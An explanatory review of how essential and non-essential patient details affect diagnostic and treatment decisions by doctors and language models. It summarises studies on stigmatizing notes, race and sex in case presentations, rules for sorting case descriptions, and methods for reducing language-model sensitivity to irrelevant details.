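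Guidelines recommend a higher dose for poorly controlled asthma. If a vignette left out the lost job and the cost, the first doctor's plan would be the correct answer.

Another actor played a 72-year-old man who was losing weight because he was intermittently homeless and got a good meal only about three times a week. Many physicians ordered tests for cancer, and only 37% of the visits ended with a plan that addressed his hunger. Some of these tests might still be reasonable, since hunger doesn't rule out cancer, but he needs food whatever the results.

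Vignettes drawn from medical records may already lack such facts. Schwartz and colleagues estimated that errors in the 399 visits cost about $174,000, but only $8,745 of that, or 5%, was detectable from the records alone. If a doctor never asks about money, the higher dose looks sensible in the note. Schwartz and Weiner own a company that sells consulting based on this method, so they benefit if the problem looks large, but the error rates are high enough to matter even if they are somewhat inflated.

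### Hints that call for a question

Attention to context seems to help real patients too. In *Patient-Centered Decision Making and Health Care Outcomes* (Weiner, Schwartz and colleagues, 2013), patients at two US veterans' clinics carried hidden recorders into appointments with 139 residents, who had agreed to take part. The researchers looked for "contextual red flags", signs that something in a patient's life may be affecting their health, such as missed appointments or worsening diabetes. The red flag improved in 68 of 96 cases (71%) when the resident's plan addressed the underlying problem, compared with 28 of 61 (46%) when it did not.

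Patients weren't randomly assigned to the two groups, and a problem that is easy to address may also be easy to solve. Any fall in blood pressure counted as an improvement, which is a lenient standard, but it applied to both groups. The people who judged the outcomes didn't know how the resident had performed.

Some of the red flags in the same recordings were false alarms, so a doctor shouldn't assume that every hint matters. The researchers confirmed a relevant problem behind 208 of the 548 flags, or 38%. The true share is probably higher, because the residents asked about only 177 of the flags and some patients never mentioned the reason.

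Many red flags can also prejudice readers against the patient, like the missed appointment and untaken medicine in the stigmatizing notes given to models. Deleting these facts would hide a possible problem, and holding them against the patient would make it worse. It is better to ask the patient why, but residents asked about only 17% of the flags for missed appointments. In the interviews for *On paper it was a surgical success*, the spoken clue that specialists recognised most often was a patient's resistance to treatment, which a note might record as "refuses".

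The same goes for the models that expected homeless patients not to follow treatment. Choosing a treatment the patient can manage, such as a drug that doesn't need a fridge, would be more useful.

### Four ways a personal fact can matter

The table gives an example of each way a personal fact can be essential. The first two come from Weiner's work.

| How the fact matters | Example | What it should change |
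|---|---|---|
| Exposure or risk | A patient with carpal tunnel syndrome keeps doing the activity that brought it on | The explanation for the symptoms, and the advice |
| Constraint on treatment | A patient whose diabetes is out of control has started working nights | The timing of the insulin, rather than the dose |
| Preference | A patient with cancer cares more about quality of life than length of life | How aggressive the treatment is |
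| Safety | A patient with a broken wrist is afraid of a violent partner | Whether it is safe to send the patient home |

Exposures often help with the diagnosis, while the other kinds of fact mostly affect what to do next.

One fact can matter in several ways. Homelessness, for example, can explain frostbite and also make medicines hard to store. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI) describes a mother who wanted weight-loss surgery so that caring for her son would be easier. Because of earlier operations, she would have needed open surgery and could not have lifted anything heavy for 40 days afterwards. She didn't want anyone else to look after him, so she and her doctor postponed the operation. Their decision depended on both a constraint, her caring duties, and a preference, her wish to carry them out herself.

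### When models should respond and don't

Language models make contextual errors too. According to *Evaluating the Utility of Personal Health Records in Personalized Health AI* (2026), a model with access to patients' records sometimes gave generic advice that ignored pregnancy, hospice care or documented financial barriers. This error was less common than some of the model's other failures.

In March 2026, Basu tested whether models respond to what patients say they want (*The Value Sensitivity Gap*, 2026). Four models were given two cases, one about cancer care and one about chest discomfort, each in 13 versions. One version stated no preference, and the other twelve covered six kinds of preference, each in two opposite forms. For example, one patient puts quality of life first and another wants to live as long as possible whatever the side effects. The models recommended a treatment and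 rated its aggressiveness from 1 to 5. Basu had predicted whether the rating would rise or fall for eight of the twelve preferences.

| Model | Rating with no preference | Average change, in points | Changes in the predicted direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 0.6 | 6 of 8 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 0.7 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 0.5 | 5 of 8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 1.1 | 8 of 8 |

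All four models reported every time that they had acknowledged the patient's values. This means little, because they were instructed to take stated preferences into account and to mark whether they had done so. Telling GPT-5.2 to list the patient's values before answering didn't make its ratings change more.

The changes of 0.5 to 1.1 points are 13 to 27% of the largest possible change, which is 4 points. Basu reports them as 3 to 7%, apparently from dividing by four twice.

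Even the corrected percentages make the models look less responsive than they were. A model that starts at 2 can drop by only one point, and the averages include four preferences that Basu didn't expect to change the rating. Some of Basu's predictions are also doubtful. If a model has already recommended conventional treatment, a patient's request for it is no reason for a more aggressive recommendation. A preference for natural remedies shouldn't stop a doctor from checking the heart of someone with chest discomfort.

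The experiment can't rank the models, because it used only two cases, ran each version once and relied on ratings that the models gave themselves. It is more useful as an example of a test in which giving the same answer can be a mistake. A model that gave identical advice to the patient who wants to avoid side effects and the one who wants to live as long as possible would look consistent, but the advice would be wrong for at least one of them.

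### Race in the opening line

Some American doctors state the patient's race when they introduce a case, as in "a 40-year-old Black woman". *Attitudes of Family Medicine Program Directors on Including Race in Clinical Presentations* (McLean, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2021 survey of 260 people who run training programmes for family doctors. Of these, 35.8% opposed the practice, 45.8% supported it in select circumstances and 18.5% supported it in all.

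One argument for naming race early is that some diseases are more common in some groups. Another is that racism affects health, so a doctor should have it in mind from the start. In the focus groups in *Is race medically relevant?*, most Black physicians said that knowing a patient's race would affect their treatment decisions, while few white physicians did. A third argument is that doctors can't decide whether a patient's race is relevant if they aren't told it. In Finucane's (2014) *Mention of a Patient's "Race" in Clinical Presentations*, a fictional senior doctor says this to a student who left out race as irrelevant.

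Finucane sides with the student, arguing that race is a poor guide to ancestry, that doctors often guess it instead of asking, and that it can stand in for a stereotype. Finucane also cites a small study of residents' case presentations. Among patients described in a possibly unflattering way, the residents named the race of all 10 Black patients but only 4 of 9 white patients. A split at least that uneven would arise by chance about 1% of the time. *Should We Mention Race or Ethnicity at the Beginning of Case Presentations?* (Smith, 2022) summarises a similar argument by Brett and Goodman, who add that mentioning race early could cause premature closure.

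The two sides also disagree about how informative race is. A doctor writing in Sensible Medicine argues that its likelihood ratios are always close to one, and gives sarcoidosis as an example. But the fourfold difference between groups in the NBME guide implies a higher ratio. If people of African ancestry make up 13% of the population, that difference means they account for about 37% of sarcoidosis patients, so the ratio is 0.37 ÷ 0.13, or about 2.9. The doctor's claim that symptoms and scans matter far more is better supported.

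Information can improve a prediction without helping patients much. *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity* (Coots, Saghafian and colleagues, 2025) examines this for breast cancer, lung cancer and cardiovascular disease. The researchers said in an interview with Harvard Kennedy School that race improves the predictions but that the benefit to patients is often small.

In an invented example, screening is worthwhile above a risk of 2%, and knowing a patient's race raises the estimate from 1.9% to 2.1%. The decision changes, but the net benefit of screening is small so close to the threshold. For a patient whose estimate rises from 6% to 7%, the decision stays the same. Coots and colleagues note that knowing a patient's race may be more useful when there isn't enough care for everyone.

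Manski, Mullahy and Venkataramani (2023), in *Using measures of race to make clinical predictions*, argue that patients of all races benefit when doctors use race along with other information. That benefit could be small. The argument also assumes that doctors give race the right weight, and the residents in the stomach cancer case were misled by painkillers, a much less loaded fact.

Moving race out of the opening line doesn't harm careful readers and may help others, since residents did worst when a distracting feature came at the beginning of a complex case. This is an inference, because those experiments didn't vary the position of race, but it seems a good enough reason to mention race later.

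Most of these opponents of mentioning race early don't want to remove it altogether. Finucane would put it in the social history or the physical examination when it is relevant, and the Sensible Medicine essay says it probably always belongs in the social history. Brett and Goodman would allow it at the start if it pointed almost certainly to one diagnosis. *Race, ethnicity, and gender representation in clinical case vignettes* (Lee, Gilliland and colleagues, 2022) warns that mentioning race without context can reinforce bias, but that leaving it out may teach students to ignore culture. The US licensing exam presents race as the patient's own description and treats ancestry, if known, as possibly relevant to disease (USMLE).

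### When the patient's sex changes the odds

A patient's sex changes the probability of a disease when, among patients with the same complaint, one sex has it more often. Suppose half the patients with a complaint are women, and a fairly rare cause of it is r times as common in women as in men. Women then make up r ÷ (1 + r) of the patients with the disease and about half of the rest, which gives these likelihood ratios:

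ratio for "female" = 2r ÷ (1 + r)

ratio for "male" = 2 ÷ (1 + r)

| How much more common in women | Ratio for "female" | Ratio for "male" |
|---|---|---|
| Equally common | 1 | 1 |
| 3 times | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 9 times, roughly as for lupus | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| Only in women | 2 | 0 |

Learning that the patient is a woman can therefore at most double the odds of such a disease, while learning that the patient is a man can rule it out. The largest effects come from anatomy. A young woman with lower abdominal pain needs a pregnancy test, because a pregnancy outside the womb can kill her. A transgender man may need one too, so for this question a vignette should make clear which organs the patient has. If the case already includes a positive pregnancy test, calling the patient a woman adds no information.

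An exam question may mention a patient's sex even when it isn't clinically relevant. ABR's *Guidelines for sex and gender term usage* (2025), written for radiology exams, allow writers to include patient characteristics that are clinically relevant or that improve the wrong answer choices.

In *Gender Bias in Large Language Models for Healthcare*, Liu, Ke and colleagues (2025) tested in October 2025 whether models judge the relevance of a patient's gender consistently. They kept the patients the same but told six models to act as a female doctor, a male doctor or a doctor of unspecified gender. Each model diagnosed 117 published cases and answered whether the patient's gender was relevant to the diagnosis and, in a separate prompt, whether it was necessary.

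The role rarely affected whether a diagnosis was correct. For every model, the diagnoses were right in all three roles or wrong in all three in more than 90% of cases. Judgements of relevance were less stable. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in all three roles in over 90% of cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 81% and Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, in 59%. Random variation could explain some of the changes, but Llama called the patient's gender relevant significantly more often in the male role than in the female one.

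The models also sometimes contradicted themselves. For infectious diseases, GPT-4.1 in the unspecified role called gender relevant in 20% of cases and necessary in 40%, although anything necessary must be relevant. Both percentages are multiples of 20, so there may have been only five infectious disease cases, and the contradiction would then come from a single case.

Liu and colleagues had no expert judgments of when gender was relevant, so they measured consistency rather than accuracy. A model that always answered "no" would have scored 100% on consistency.

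### Testing for both mistakes

Most experiments on bias in language models check only whether an answer stays the same when it should. Suppose a test has 100 pairs of vignettes that differ in a non-essential detail. A model that ignores every personal detail scores 100, and one that changes its answer with every detail scores 0. Neither is fit to advise patients, but the first model's flaw shows up only if the test also includes pairs that differ in an essential detail. The first model would get all of those wrong, while the second would change its answer, though perhaps to a wrong one.

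The two scores should stay separate because averaging them would give both models about 50% and hide that they fail in opposite ways.

Some evidence suggests that reducing bias in models can make them ignore differences that matter. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) gave ten models 16,000 questions to test whether they treat groups differently when they should, as with a military draft that applies only to men. They found that existing methods of reducing bias may make models do worse on such questions. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) suggests that models may have the relevant information but default to equal treatment because it is simpler. Models did better when they identified the relevant differences before deciding.

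A good medical test would use the same details in pairs of cases where they should change the answer and in pairs where they should not. A model could then not pass by learning a list of words to ignore. For example, night shifts should change the plan for a patient who takes insulin but not the diagnosis of a broken ankle. A lost job should change Aaron James's prescription but not the reading of his chest X-ray.

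## How can a case description be sorted and rewritten?

A writer can sort a case by stating the decision to be made and asking whether each detail could change it. In an emergency note about chest pain, for example, the writer would cut the patient's divorce but keep her cocaine use. Journals, examiners and teachers have similar rules, although examiners have good reasons to leave some irrelevant details in. The evidence that sorting or rewriting improves doctors' decisions is mostly indirect.

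### What would change the decision?

The writer first states the decision precisely, such as "What tests and treatment does this patient need in the next hour?" The writer then imagines a different value for each detail, such as an office job instead of a cleaning job, and asks whether the best decision would change and for what medical reason. The detail might cause a disease, make it measurably more common, affect which treatment is safe or make a plan impractical. A belief that patients like this one exaggerate does not count as a medical reason.

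The answers lead to four actions:

1. Keep any detail that could change the decision.
2. Replace a judgement with the observation behind it.
3. Move a detail that matters only for a later decision to the end of the note.
4. Drop everything else from the description, but leave it in the patient's full record.

Testing details one at a time can fail when a case is close to a threshold. Suppose doctors will send a patient home if the chance of a heart attack is below 1%, and this patient's chance is 2%. Two independent details each have a likelihood ratio of 0.6. Either one alone lowers the chance to about 1.2%, which doesn't change the decision, but together they lower it to about 0.7%, which does. In close cases, the writer should therefore also consider the details together.

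The writer also has to consider every serious diagnosis that is still possible, not just the most likely one. Shimizu and Dror (2023), in *History information management strategy for minimising biases and noise*, describe a 42-year-old man with unexplained fever and pain all over. He had caught trichinosis, a parasitic infection, from bear meat he ate on holiday. A writer who assumed he had flu would probably have left out the holiday. The less certain the diagnosis, the more of the patient's travel, work and diet the description should include.

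### Sorting a note about chest pain

This invented emergency note has six lines:

> 46-year-old cleaner, divorced last year, known anxiety.
> Frequent flyer, fifth visit this year.
> Claims crushing chest pain for two hours, going into right arm.
> Cocaine abuser, admits using last night.
> Sweating. Pulse 108, blood pressure 164/96, oxygen saturation 98%.
> Non-compliant, missed both cardiology appointments.

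Sorting the details in the note requires a few facts that it leaves out. Suppose the patient says that the pain began while she was watching television, that she used cocaine at about 11 p.m. and that the appointments clashed with her morning shifts. Her record includes an ECG from June. The doctor must decide what tests and treatment she needs in the next hour.

| Detail | Could it change the decision? | Verdict |
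|---|---|---|
| Divorce | No, she needs the same tests whether or not she is married | Drop |
| Anxiety | No, but it may matter if the tests find nothing | Move |
| "Frequent flyer", fifth visit | The label could not, but doctors can compare the June tracing with today's | Replace with the tracing |
| "Cocaine abuser" | Yes, cocaine can cause a heart attack and affects which drugs are safe | Keep, and give the time of use |
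| Cleaning job | No, because the pain began at rest and at home | Move |
| "Non-compliant", missed appointments | Partly, because no cardiologist has assessed her yet | Keep that fact, and move the reason |

The rewritten note could read:

> A 46-year-old woman has had crushing chest pain for two hours, spreading to her right arm. It began while she was watching television.
> She is sweating. Her pulse is 108, blood pressure 164/96 and oxygen saturation 98%.
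> She used cocaine at about 11 p.m. yesterday.
> A heart tracing from June is available for comparison. Cardiology has not yet assessed her.
> The remaining details are for later. She has an anxiety disorder. She missed two cardiology appointments because of morning shifts as a cleaner, so she should be offered afternoon appointments.

The cocaine use is both prejudicial and essential. Cocaine narrows the arteries of the heart, and doctors often avoid beta-blockers, a common group of heart drugs, in patients who show signs of recent use. If an editor removed the cocaine use to prevent prejudice, the patient might get the wrong drug. The word "abuser" adds no information beyond the time of use, and "admits" makes an ordinary answer sound like a confession.

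The job matters less than the question it raises, which is what she was doing when the pain started. If she had been mixing bleach with another cleaning product, the fumes might have caused the pain and would belong in the first line. The divorce is a slightly closer call than the table suggests, because a sudden emotional shock can trigger a heart condition that resembles a heart attack. But a divorce last year is hardly a sudden shock, and doctors would begin with the same tests anyway.

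The patient's sex only just qualifies as an essential detail. A man with these symptoms would need the same blood test, but many laboratories use different limits for men and women to interpret the result.

The right-arm pain, one of the strongest signs of a heart attack in the studies of chest pain, has moved from the third line to the first. The rewritten note is also longer, since an observation usually takes more words than a label. The added length and the time it takes to ask the extra questions are real drawbacks in a busy department.

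### Rules for journals, exams and teaching cases

Medical journals have a rule worded much like this procedure, but its purpose is privacy. *Protection of Research Participants*, from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, states that "Nonessential identifying details should be omitted." The word "anxious" identifies nobody, so the rule doesn't cover it. An unusual job can both identify a patient and explain the disease, in which case the journal may publish it if the patient consents. The committee also requires that any change made to hide a patient's identity leave the scientific meaning intact. Science Editor, a publication for journal editors, recommends a broader rule closer to the sorting procedure: include only the details that readers need to understand and interpret the report.

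Exam writers sometimes remove a detail because it is too informative. In an example from the NBME guide, a 22-year-old man from Greece has anaemia with small, pale red blood cells. The guide says that mentioning Greece makes the question too easy, because thalassaemia, an inherited blood disorder, is most common in people of Mediterranean ancestry. A doctor writing to a colleague should keep that detail because it helps the colleague reach the diagnosis.

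The NBME guide also has a flowchart for patient characteristics. Question writers use it to check whether the disease is reasonably common in the group, whether mentioning the characteristic makes the question too easy or leaving it out makes it too hard, whether the reasoning requires it, and whether it risks stereotyping. Some of these checks concern the fairness and difficulty of the exam rather than the patient's care.

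The American Board of Radiology (ABR) tells writers of radiology exams to leave out a patient's sex or gender when it isn't relevant to the answer. One of its model questions asks for the stage of a lymphoma in "a 23-year-old patient". The question could also omit the age, since the stage depends on how far the cancer has spread.

Guides for teaching cases focus more on stereotypes. *Addressing Race, Culture, and Structural Inequality in Medical Education* (Krishnan, Rabinowitz and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 63 online cases from Aquifer, a nonprofit whose courses are used by more than 95% of US MD-granting medical schools. It identified six common faults, such as blaming disease on individual behaviour without mentioning its social causes, and provided a checklist for editors. George Washington University's *Guidelines for the use of race, ethnicity and other cultural groups*, adapted from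 Aquifer's recommendations, advises teachers to minimise the use of race and ethnicity in case summaries.

One of the suggested edits replaces non-essential details with other non-essential details, whereas sorting would remove most of them. In the original Aquifer case, a child has diabetic ketoacidosis, and her Spanish-speaking family lives in a small apartment with 12 people. In the revised version, her Latino parents are middle-class, speak only English, exercise and eat well. Neither set of facts is needed for the diagnosis. Sorting would still keep the family's language for the discharge plan, because someone has to explain the insulin to the parents.

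*Addressing Race, Culture, and Structural Inequality in Medical Education* (2022), a University of Central Florida toolkit for revising cases, starts with the question of whether the information is at risk of bias. That question helps identify details to check, but it isn't enough to decide what to do with them. In the chest pain note, a reviewer using it would flag the cocaine at least as quickly as the divorce.

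### Observations and labels

Several rubrics for medical notes try to separate a patient's history from the writer's opinion. Konnayil, Varanasi and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Shape Care*, define biased language as wording that does any of four things:

- It signals doubt about the patient's experience, as "claims" does.
- It conveys a stereotype, as "substance abuser" does.
- It attributes negative characteristics to the patient's behaviour, as "noncompliant" does.
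- It introduces medically irrelevant details that may prejudice readers, such as time in prison.

Time in prison is sometimes relevant, however. Tuberculosis spreads easily in crowded prisons, so if a man is coughing and losing weight, recent time in prison is a reason to test him for it.

Some rubrics also flag observations that a doctor may need. *Health Care Practitioner Bias and Access to Inpatient Rehabilitation Services* gives an example of language that questions a patient's credibility. The note says that an injured man "states he cannot lift his right arm", although he had earlier raised both arms to pull himself up in bed. The word "although" suggests that he is lying, but the movement is useful evidence about his shoulder and nerves. A better note would report both facts without linking them: "Says he cannot lift his right arm. Earlier today, raised both arms to pull himself up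 in bed."

A neutral version should not invent facts either. *Detecting stigmatizing language with large language models* (Xavier, Carrington and Lambert, 2026) contrasts "refused to cooperate again despite multiple reminders" with "declined the procedure after risks and benefits were discussed". The second wording is kinder, but it adds a discussion of risks and benefits, so a writer can use it only if that discussion took place.

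Wilfand and Grubbs (2026), in *Beyond Words*, suggest that students rewrite a note about a "noncompliant" patient from his point of view, perhaps imagining that he has to look after a relative or fears the hospital bill. This is a good way for them to find questions to ask him, but only his answers belong in the note. Wilfand and Grubbs also pass on seven rules from a review by Healy and colleagues, including not to open with social identifiers and not to use quotations to discredit patients. A quotation can do this by drawing attention to how a patient speaks. The review *Identifying stigmatizing language in clinical documentation* gives the example of a note that quotes a patient as saying that a wound "busted open", when "the wound reopened" would give the same medical information.

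### The case for leaving noise in

Real patients mention things that don't matter, and an exam that removes these details can't test whether a doctor is able to ignore them. The NBME therefore allows some irrelevant detail, depending on the test taker's level. It recommends typical features and classic symptoms for a first-year student, while a candidate for a specialist certificate can get atypical features and an occupation that may have nothing to do with the illness. Boston University's *Best Practice MCQ* (2025) instead recommends including only the information needed to answer the question.

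Sorted cases can also mislead students. If textbook cases mention a patient's job only when it caused the disease, students will learn to treat every job as a clue. Carey-Ewend, Feinberg and colleagues (2022) found signs of this selective use of detail among 380 questions from a commercial question bank. More than 95% gave the patient's age and sex, but most other kinds of personal information appeared in fewer than 10%. Three quarters of the questions contained no irrelevant information other than age or sex.

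In an invented example, a question bank describes ten wheezing farmers, nine of whom have farmer's lung. Students who practise on it will learn that "farmer" almost always means farmer's lung, but most of the wheezing farmers they meet in a clinic may have asthma. Adding farmers with asthma to the question bank would correct this, even though "farmer" would be a non-essential detail in each of those questions.

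Krishnan and colleagues use the same idea against stereotypes. They recommend cases in which a Black child has leukaemia instead of sickle cell disease, or a trans woman has meningitis instead of HIV. These cases counter stereotypes only if they state the patient's race or gender identity. The NBME likewise accepts a patient characteristic that makes the exam as a whole more representative. Editors would miss this benefit if they judged each case separately. But they could also overcorrect. If no Black child in a course's cases had sickle cell disease, students might be slow to suspect it.

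These are good arguments for noise in teaching or exam cases, but they don't justify it in a note about a real patient. An examiner knows the answer and can check that the noise doesn't change it, while the doctor reading the chest pain note is trying to treat someone. Even in an exam, most of the noise can be harmless, such as a hobby or an old sprain. Prejudicial noise is more useful in a class, because students will meet it in real notes and a teacher can discuss how it affected their answers.

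### Findings first, background later

Another way to reduce bias is to keep the background information but reveal it later. Forensic scientists have worked on this for years, because an examiner who knows that a suspect has confessed may be more likely to see a match in a smudged fingerprint. *More on Task Relevance in Forensic Tests*, a 2015 blog post, quotes the US National Commission on Forensic Science's view that examiners "should rely solely on task-relevant information". It also mentions using conditional independence to decide what is relevant, which is close to asking whether a detail's likelihood ratio is 1 given everything else.

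Relevant information can bias an examiner too, so its order matters. *Biased and Biasing* describes linear sequential unmasking, in which examiners start with the evidence itself and only later learn about the suspect or the theory of the crime. A handwriting expert, for example, studies the disputed document before seeing the suspect's handwriting. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* describes an expanded version that orders information by how biasing, objective and relevant it is, so a forensic pathologist would begin with the body.

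For the woman with chest pain, a doctor could first read the heart tracing knowing only her age and sex, and write down the result. The doctor would then learn her symptoms, vital signs and cocaine use, and would learn about her anxiety and missed appointments only after the first blood test. Her cocaine use is highly relevant but also highly biasing, so the three criteria can conflict. A sensible rule is to reveal such a fact just before the first decision that requires it, which here is the choice of drugs.

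Staging is harder in medicine than in a forensic laboratory because the patient's story usually comes first and determines which tests to order. Shimizu and Dror try to adapt the method by having doctors collect the history under five headings: demographics, risks, exposures, symptom description, and context such as income and family. They acknowledge that this can take time. Their proposal also starts with demographics, including ethnicity, which several of the teaching guides advise against.

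Two doctors sorting the same note would probably disagree about whether some details are relevant. *What do forensic analysts consider relevant to their decision making?* (Gardner, Kelley and colleagues, 2019) found no consensus among forensic analysts, and concluded that their disciplines must agree on what is relevant before they can manage context properly. In a medical note, it seems safer to keep a disputed detail and place it late than to drop it.

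A more basic objection in the blog post is that information that might bias an examiner could also make the conclusion more accurate. Statisticians often accept a method that is slightly off on average if its estimates vary less and so tend to be closer to the truth.

Some evidence from radiology supports this objection. *The effect of clinical information on radiology reporting* reviews experiments in which radiologists read the same images with and without the patient's history. In one, seven readers looking for subtle fractures in 40 limb X-rays were significantly more accurate when the history indicated where to look. In another, six readers interpreted 43 chest X-rays more accurately with a tentative diagnosis than with only the patient's age and sex. A third experiment, with 247 cases and five readers, found no significant difference, though reading with the history took 6.5 seconds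 longer.

The benefit of clinical information can be small. *Radiology reporting* describes a 1997 study in which five radiologists' average accuracy rose from 77% without clinical information to 80% with it. They read every image without the information first and with it five months later, so practice could explain part of the rise.

These results are evidence against withholding a useful history altogether, but not against delaying it. A radiologist can record a first reading, then see the history and revise. *Influence of Prior Imaging Information on Diagnostic Accuracy for Focal Skeletal Processes* similarly suggests assessing a new bone scan before looking at earlier ones and noting any conflict in the report. This suggestion is based on old records, and the study did not compare the two reading orders.

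### Does any of this improve decisions?

The best evidence for neutral wording is the experiment on sickle cell disease, in which residents chose more intensive pain treatment after reading the neutral note. But the researchers wrote both notes carefully, so a hurried doctor's rewrite might not have the same effect.

Training can teach people to notice biased wording. Konnayil and colleagues held a one-hour workshop for 69 first-year medical students, half the class. Afterwards, the students were significantly better at identifying biased and neutral phrases in new cases. However, the second test included phrases that the workshop had just taught, the study had no comparison group, and the students had volunteered. The researchers didn't test whether the students later wrote better notes or made better decisions. Krishnan and colleagues had no outcome data for their checklist either, and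 Shimizu and Dror call for further research on their proposal.

The best evidence for dropping details comes from the experiments with distracting features, in which residents were more accurate when the case did not contain one. But the researchers knew the diagnosis when they chose what to leave out, unlike a doctor sorting a real note. Someone who believed the lawyer had an ulcer might have left out his impotence, which was a clue to cirrhosis.

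The effect of order in complex cases suggests that moving a distracting detail to the end would help, but the residents were still less accurate with a late distraction than with none. They also read the whole case before answering, whereas in staged disclosure a doctor commits to a first interpretation before seeing the background. This could protect that interpretation from bias or make the doctor too attached to it.

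In a direct test, doctors who don't know the diagnosis would sort ordinary notes. Researchers would then randomly assign other doctors to read the original, sorted or staged version. They would have to count the correct diagnoses that doctors missed because of the sorting as well as those they made because of it, so the notes should include some patients like the man who ate bear meat.

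## Can language models be made to disregard non-essential details?

Several methods make language models less sensitive to non-essential details, but none removes the effect reliably. A simple instruction helps some models and harms others. More reasoning helps a little, and rewriting the case first seems to work best when the original contains all the facts. Changing the model's internals works in simple exercises but has much less effect on realistic cases. Some methods close the gap between patients only by giving everyone worse answers, so a fair test must also measure accuracy.

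### Telling the model to ignore irrelevant facts

Bhansali, Westover and Goldenholz (2025), in *Is it possible to vaccinate AI against bias?*, tested a simple remedy, adding a sentence to the end of the question. They wrote two epilepsy cases, each with a high-status and a low-status patient. In the diagnostic case, a 32-year-old has had three episodes of falling down shaking, losing consciousness and wetting themselves, but their brain scan and EEG (a recording of the brain's electrical activity) are normal. The patient is either a male banker from Texas or an undocumented woman from Mexico who "smells terrible" and wears dirty clothes. In the treatment case, a patient taking epilepsy medicine has had one seizure in the past year, and the model must say whether to change the medicine.

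The extra sentence told the model to consider what would happen if the irrelevant facts were different, and to answer with those facts removed. The model had to decide which facts were irrelevant. Six models answered each version ten times with the sentence and ten times without it, giving 480 answers. Each cell in the table shows the percentage of correct answers for the high-status patient, then for the low-status one.

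| Model | Diagnosis, no instruction | Diagnosis, with instruction | Treatment, no instruction | Treatment, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 70 / 0 | 100 / 100 | 70 / 0 | 80 / 90 |
| GPT-5.2 | 80 / 50 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 70 | 100 / 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 / 30 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 20 | 70 / 60 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0 / 0 | 20 / 0 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Grok 4.1 | 60 / 0 | 10 / 20 | 10 / 30 | 30 / 0 |
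| Kimi-K2 | 40 / 0 | 80 / 30 | 0 / 10 | 20 / 0 |
| All six | 58 / 13 | 68 / 42 | 63 / 38 | 67 / 58 |

The average gap fell from 45 to 27 points in diagnosis and from 25 to 8 in treatment. But the diagnostic gap narrowed in three models and widened in the other three. Some of these changes are probably noise, such as Sonnet's fall from 30% to 0%, which is a difference of three answers, but Gemini's rise from 0% to 100% is too large to be noise.

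The instruction also raised diagnostic accuracy for the banker, so it may have worked partly by making the models recheck their diagnoses. Adding a different sentence of the same length would have tested this. The two patients also differ in sex, which is a weak clue to the diagnosis. Functional seizures, which resemble epilepsy but don't come from abnormal electrical activity in the brain, are more common in women. A fairer comparison would have varied only the patient's status.

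Earlier evidence on remedies looked encouraging. Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, reviewed 24 studies published by July 2024. Seven tried a remedy, and six of those reported less bias, though Omar, Sorin and colleagues warn that studies with negative results are less likely to be published.

Newer tests of instructions are more discouraging. In *Same Illness, Different Voice*, a model retold 1,000 exam cases in a clinician's voice and in two patients' voices, one shaped by money troubles and one by family and tradition. Eleven small and medium-sized open models were on average 9.8 points less accurate with the patients' versions than with the clinician's. Telling the models to ignore how the patient spoke cut the gap to 8.5 points, but only because accuracy on the clinician's version fell by 1.3 points,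 while accuracy on the patients' versions barely improved.

An instruction can also lower a model's accuracy even if it corrects a larger share of the wrong answers than it makes wrong of the right ones. Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, asked Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, whether hospital summaries showed any of 16 diseases. Telling it to rely on clinical findings corrected 12.9% of its wrong answers and made 2.8% of its right answers wrong. The paper's figures imply that the model was already right about 87% of the time, so the instruction corrected roughly 290 answers and made roughly 410 wrong.

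### An instruction that adds details

Some guidance recommends telling medical models to pay attention to equity. Mardian and Liu (2026), in *Demographic Injection in Medical Language Models under Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion Prompts*, found that a one-sentence instruction to do so leads models to bring up race, income or sex when these aren't in the question. Across 47 models, the share of answers that did so rose from 0.7% to 33.1%. An instruction of similar length about avoiding diagnostic errors had far less effect.

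Most of these additions were general remarks about populations and didn't change the answer. In 2.4% of answers, though, they changed the model's choice, nearly always to a wrong option. In one example, a 40-year-old woman has a painless swelling in her neck and signs of an overactive thyroid. Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly diagnosed silent thyroiditis without the equity sentence. When the sentence was added, the model discussed rates in "Black and Hispanic women" and chose Hashimoto's thyroiditis, although the question didn't give her race.

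Overall accuracy fell by only 0.8 points, from 72.8% to 72.0%. If the added material really spoiled 2.4% of answers, the instruction must have improved some others. The model judging the answers may also have attributed mistakes to the added material that had other causes.

### Reasoning longer and rewriting the case

Huang and colleagues tried two remedies for stigmatizing notes. For each of their four conditions, they used the model whose treatment choices had shifted most: DeepSeek for sickle cell disease, Qwen for obesity, Gemini for cirrhosis and Llama for fibromyalgia.

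Setting the model's reasoning to its highest level reduced the shift towards less treatment but didn't remove it, and it helped less as the number of stigmatizing passages grew. In the cirrhosis case, it had almost no benefit in the most heavily altered notes.

Then they had the model rewrite the note in neutral language and choose a treatment from its own rewrite. They defined doubt, blame and disparagement in the instructions, and told the model to keep all the clinical information and add nothing. Rewriting worked less well than reasoning, and neither remedy improved the models' attitude scores much.

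Huang and colleagues conclude that models struggle to recognise stigmatizing language even though it influences them. Another possible reason for the remaining gap is that some of the stigmatizing notes lacked facts that were in the neutral notes, and a rewrite could restore those only by making them up. Part of the gap may therefore not be bias. Giving the models a rewrite by a doctor who had seen only the stigmatizing note would show how much of the gap any rewrite could close.

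Rewriting worked better in *Same Illness, Different Voice*, where the patients' accounts kept the original facts. Rewriting cut the gap from 9.8 to 4.7 points and raised accuracy on the patients' versions by 3.9 points. Reasoning step by step improved accuracy for every voice but barely narrowed the gap.

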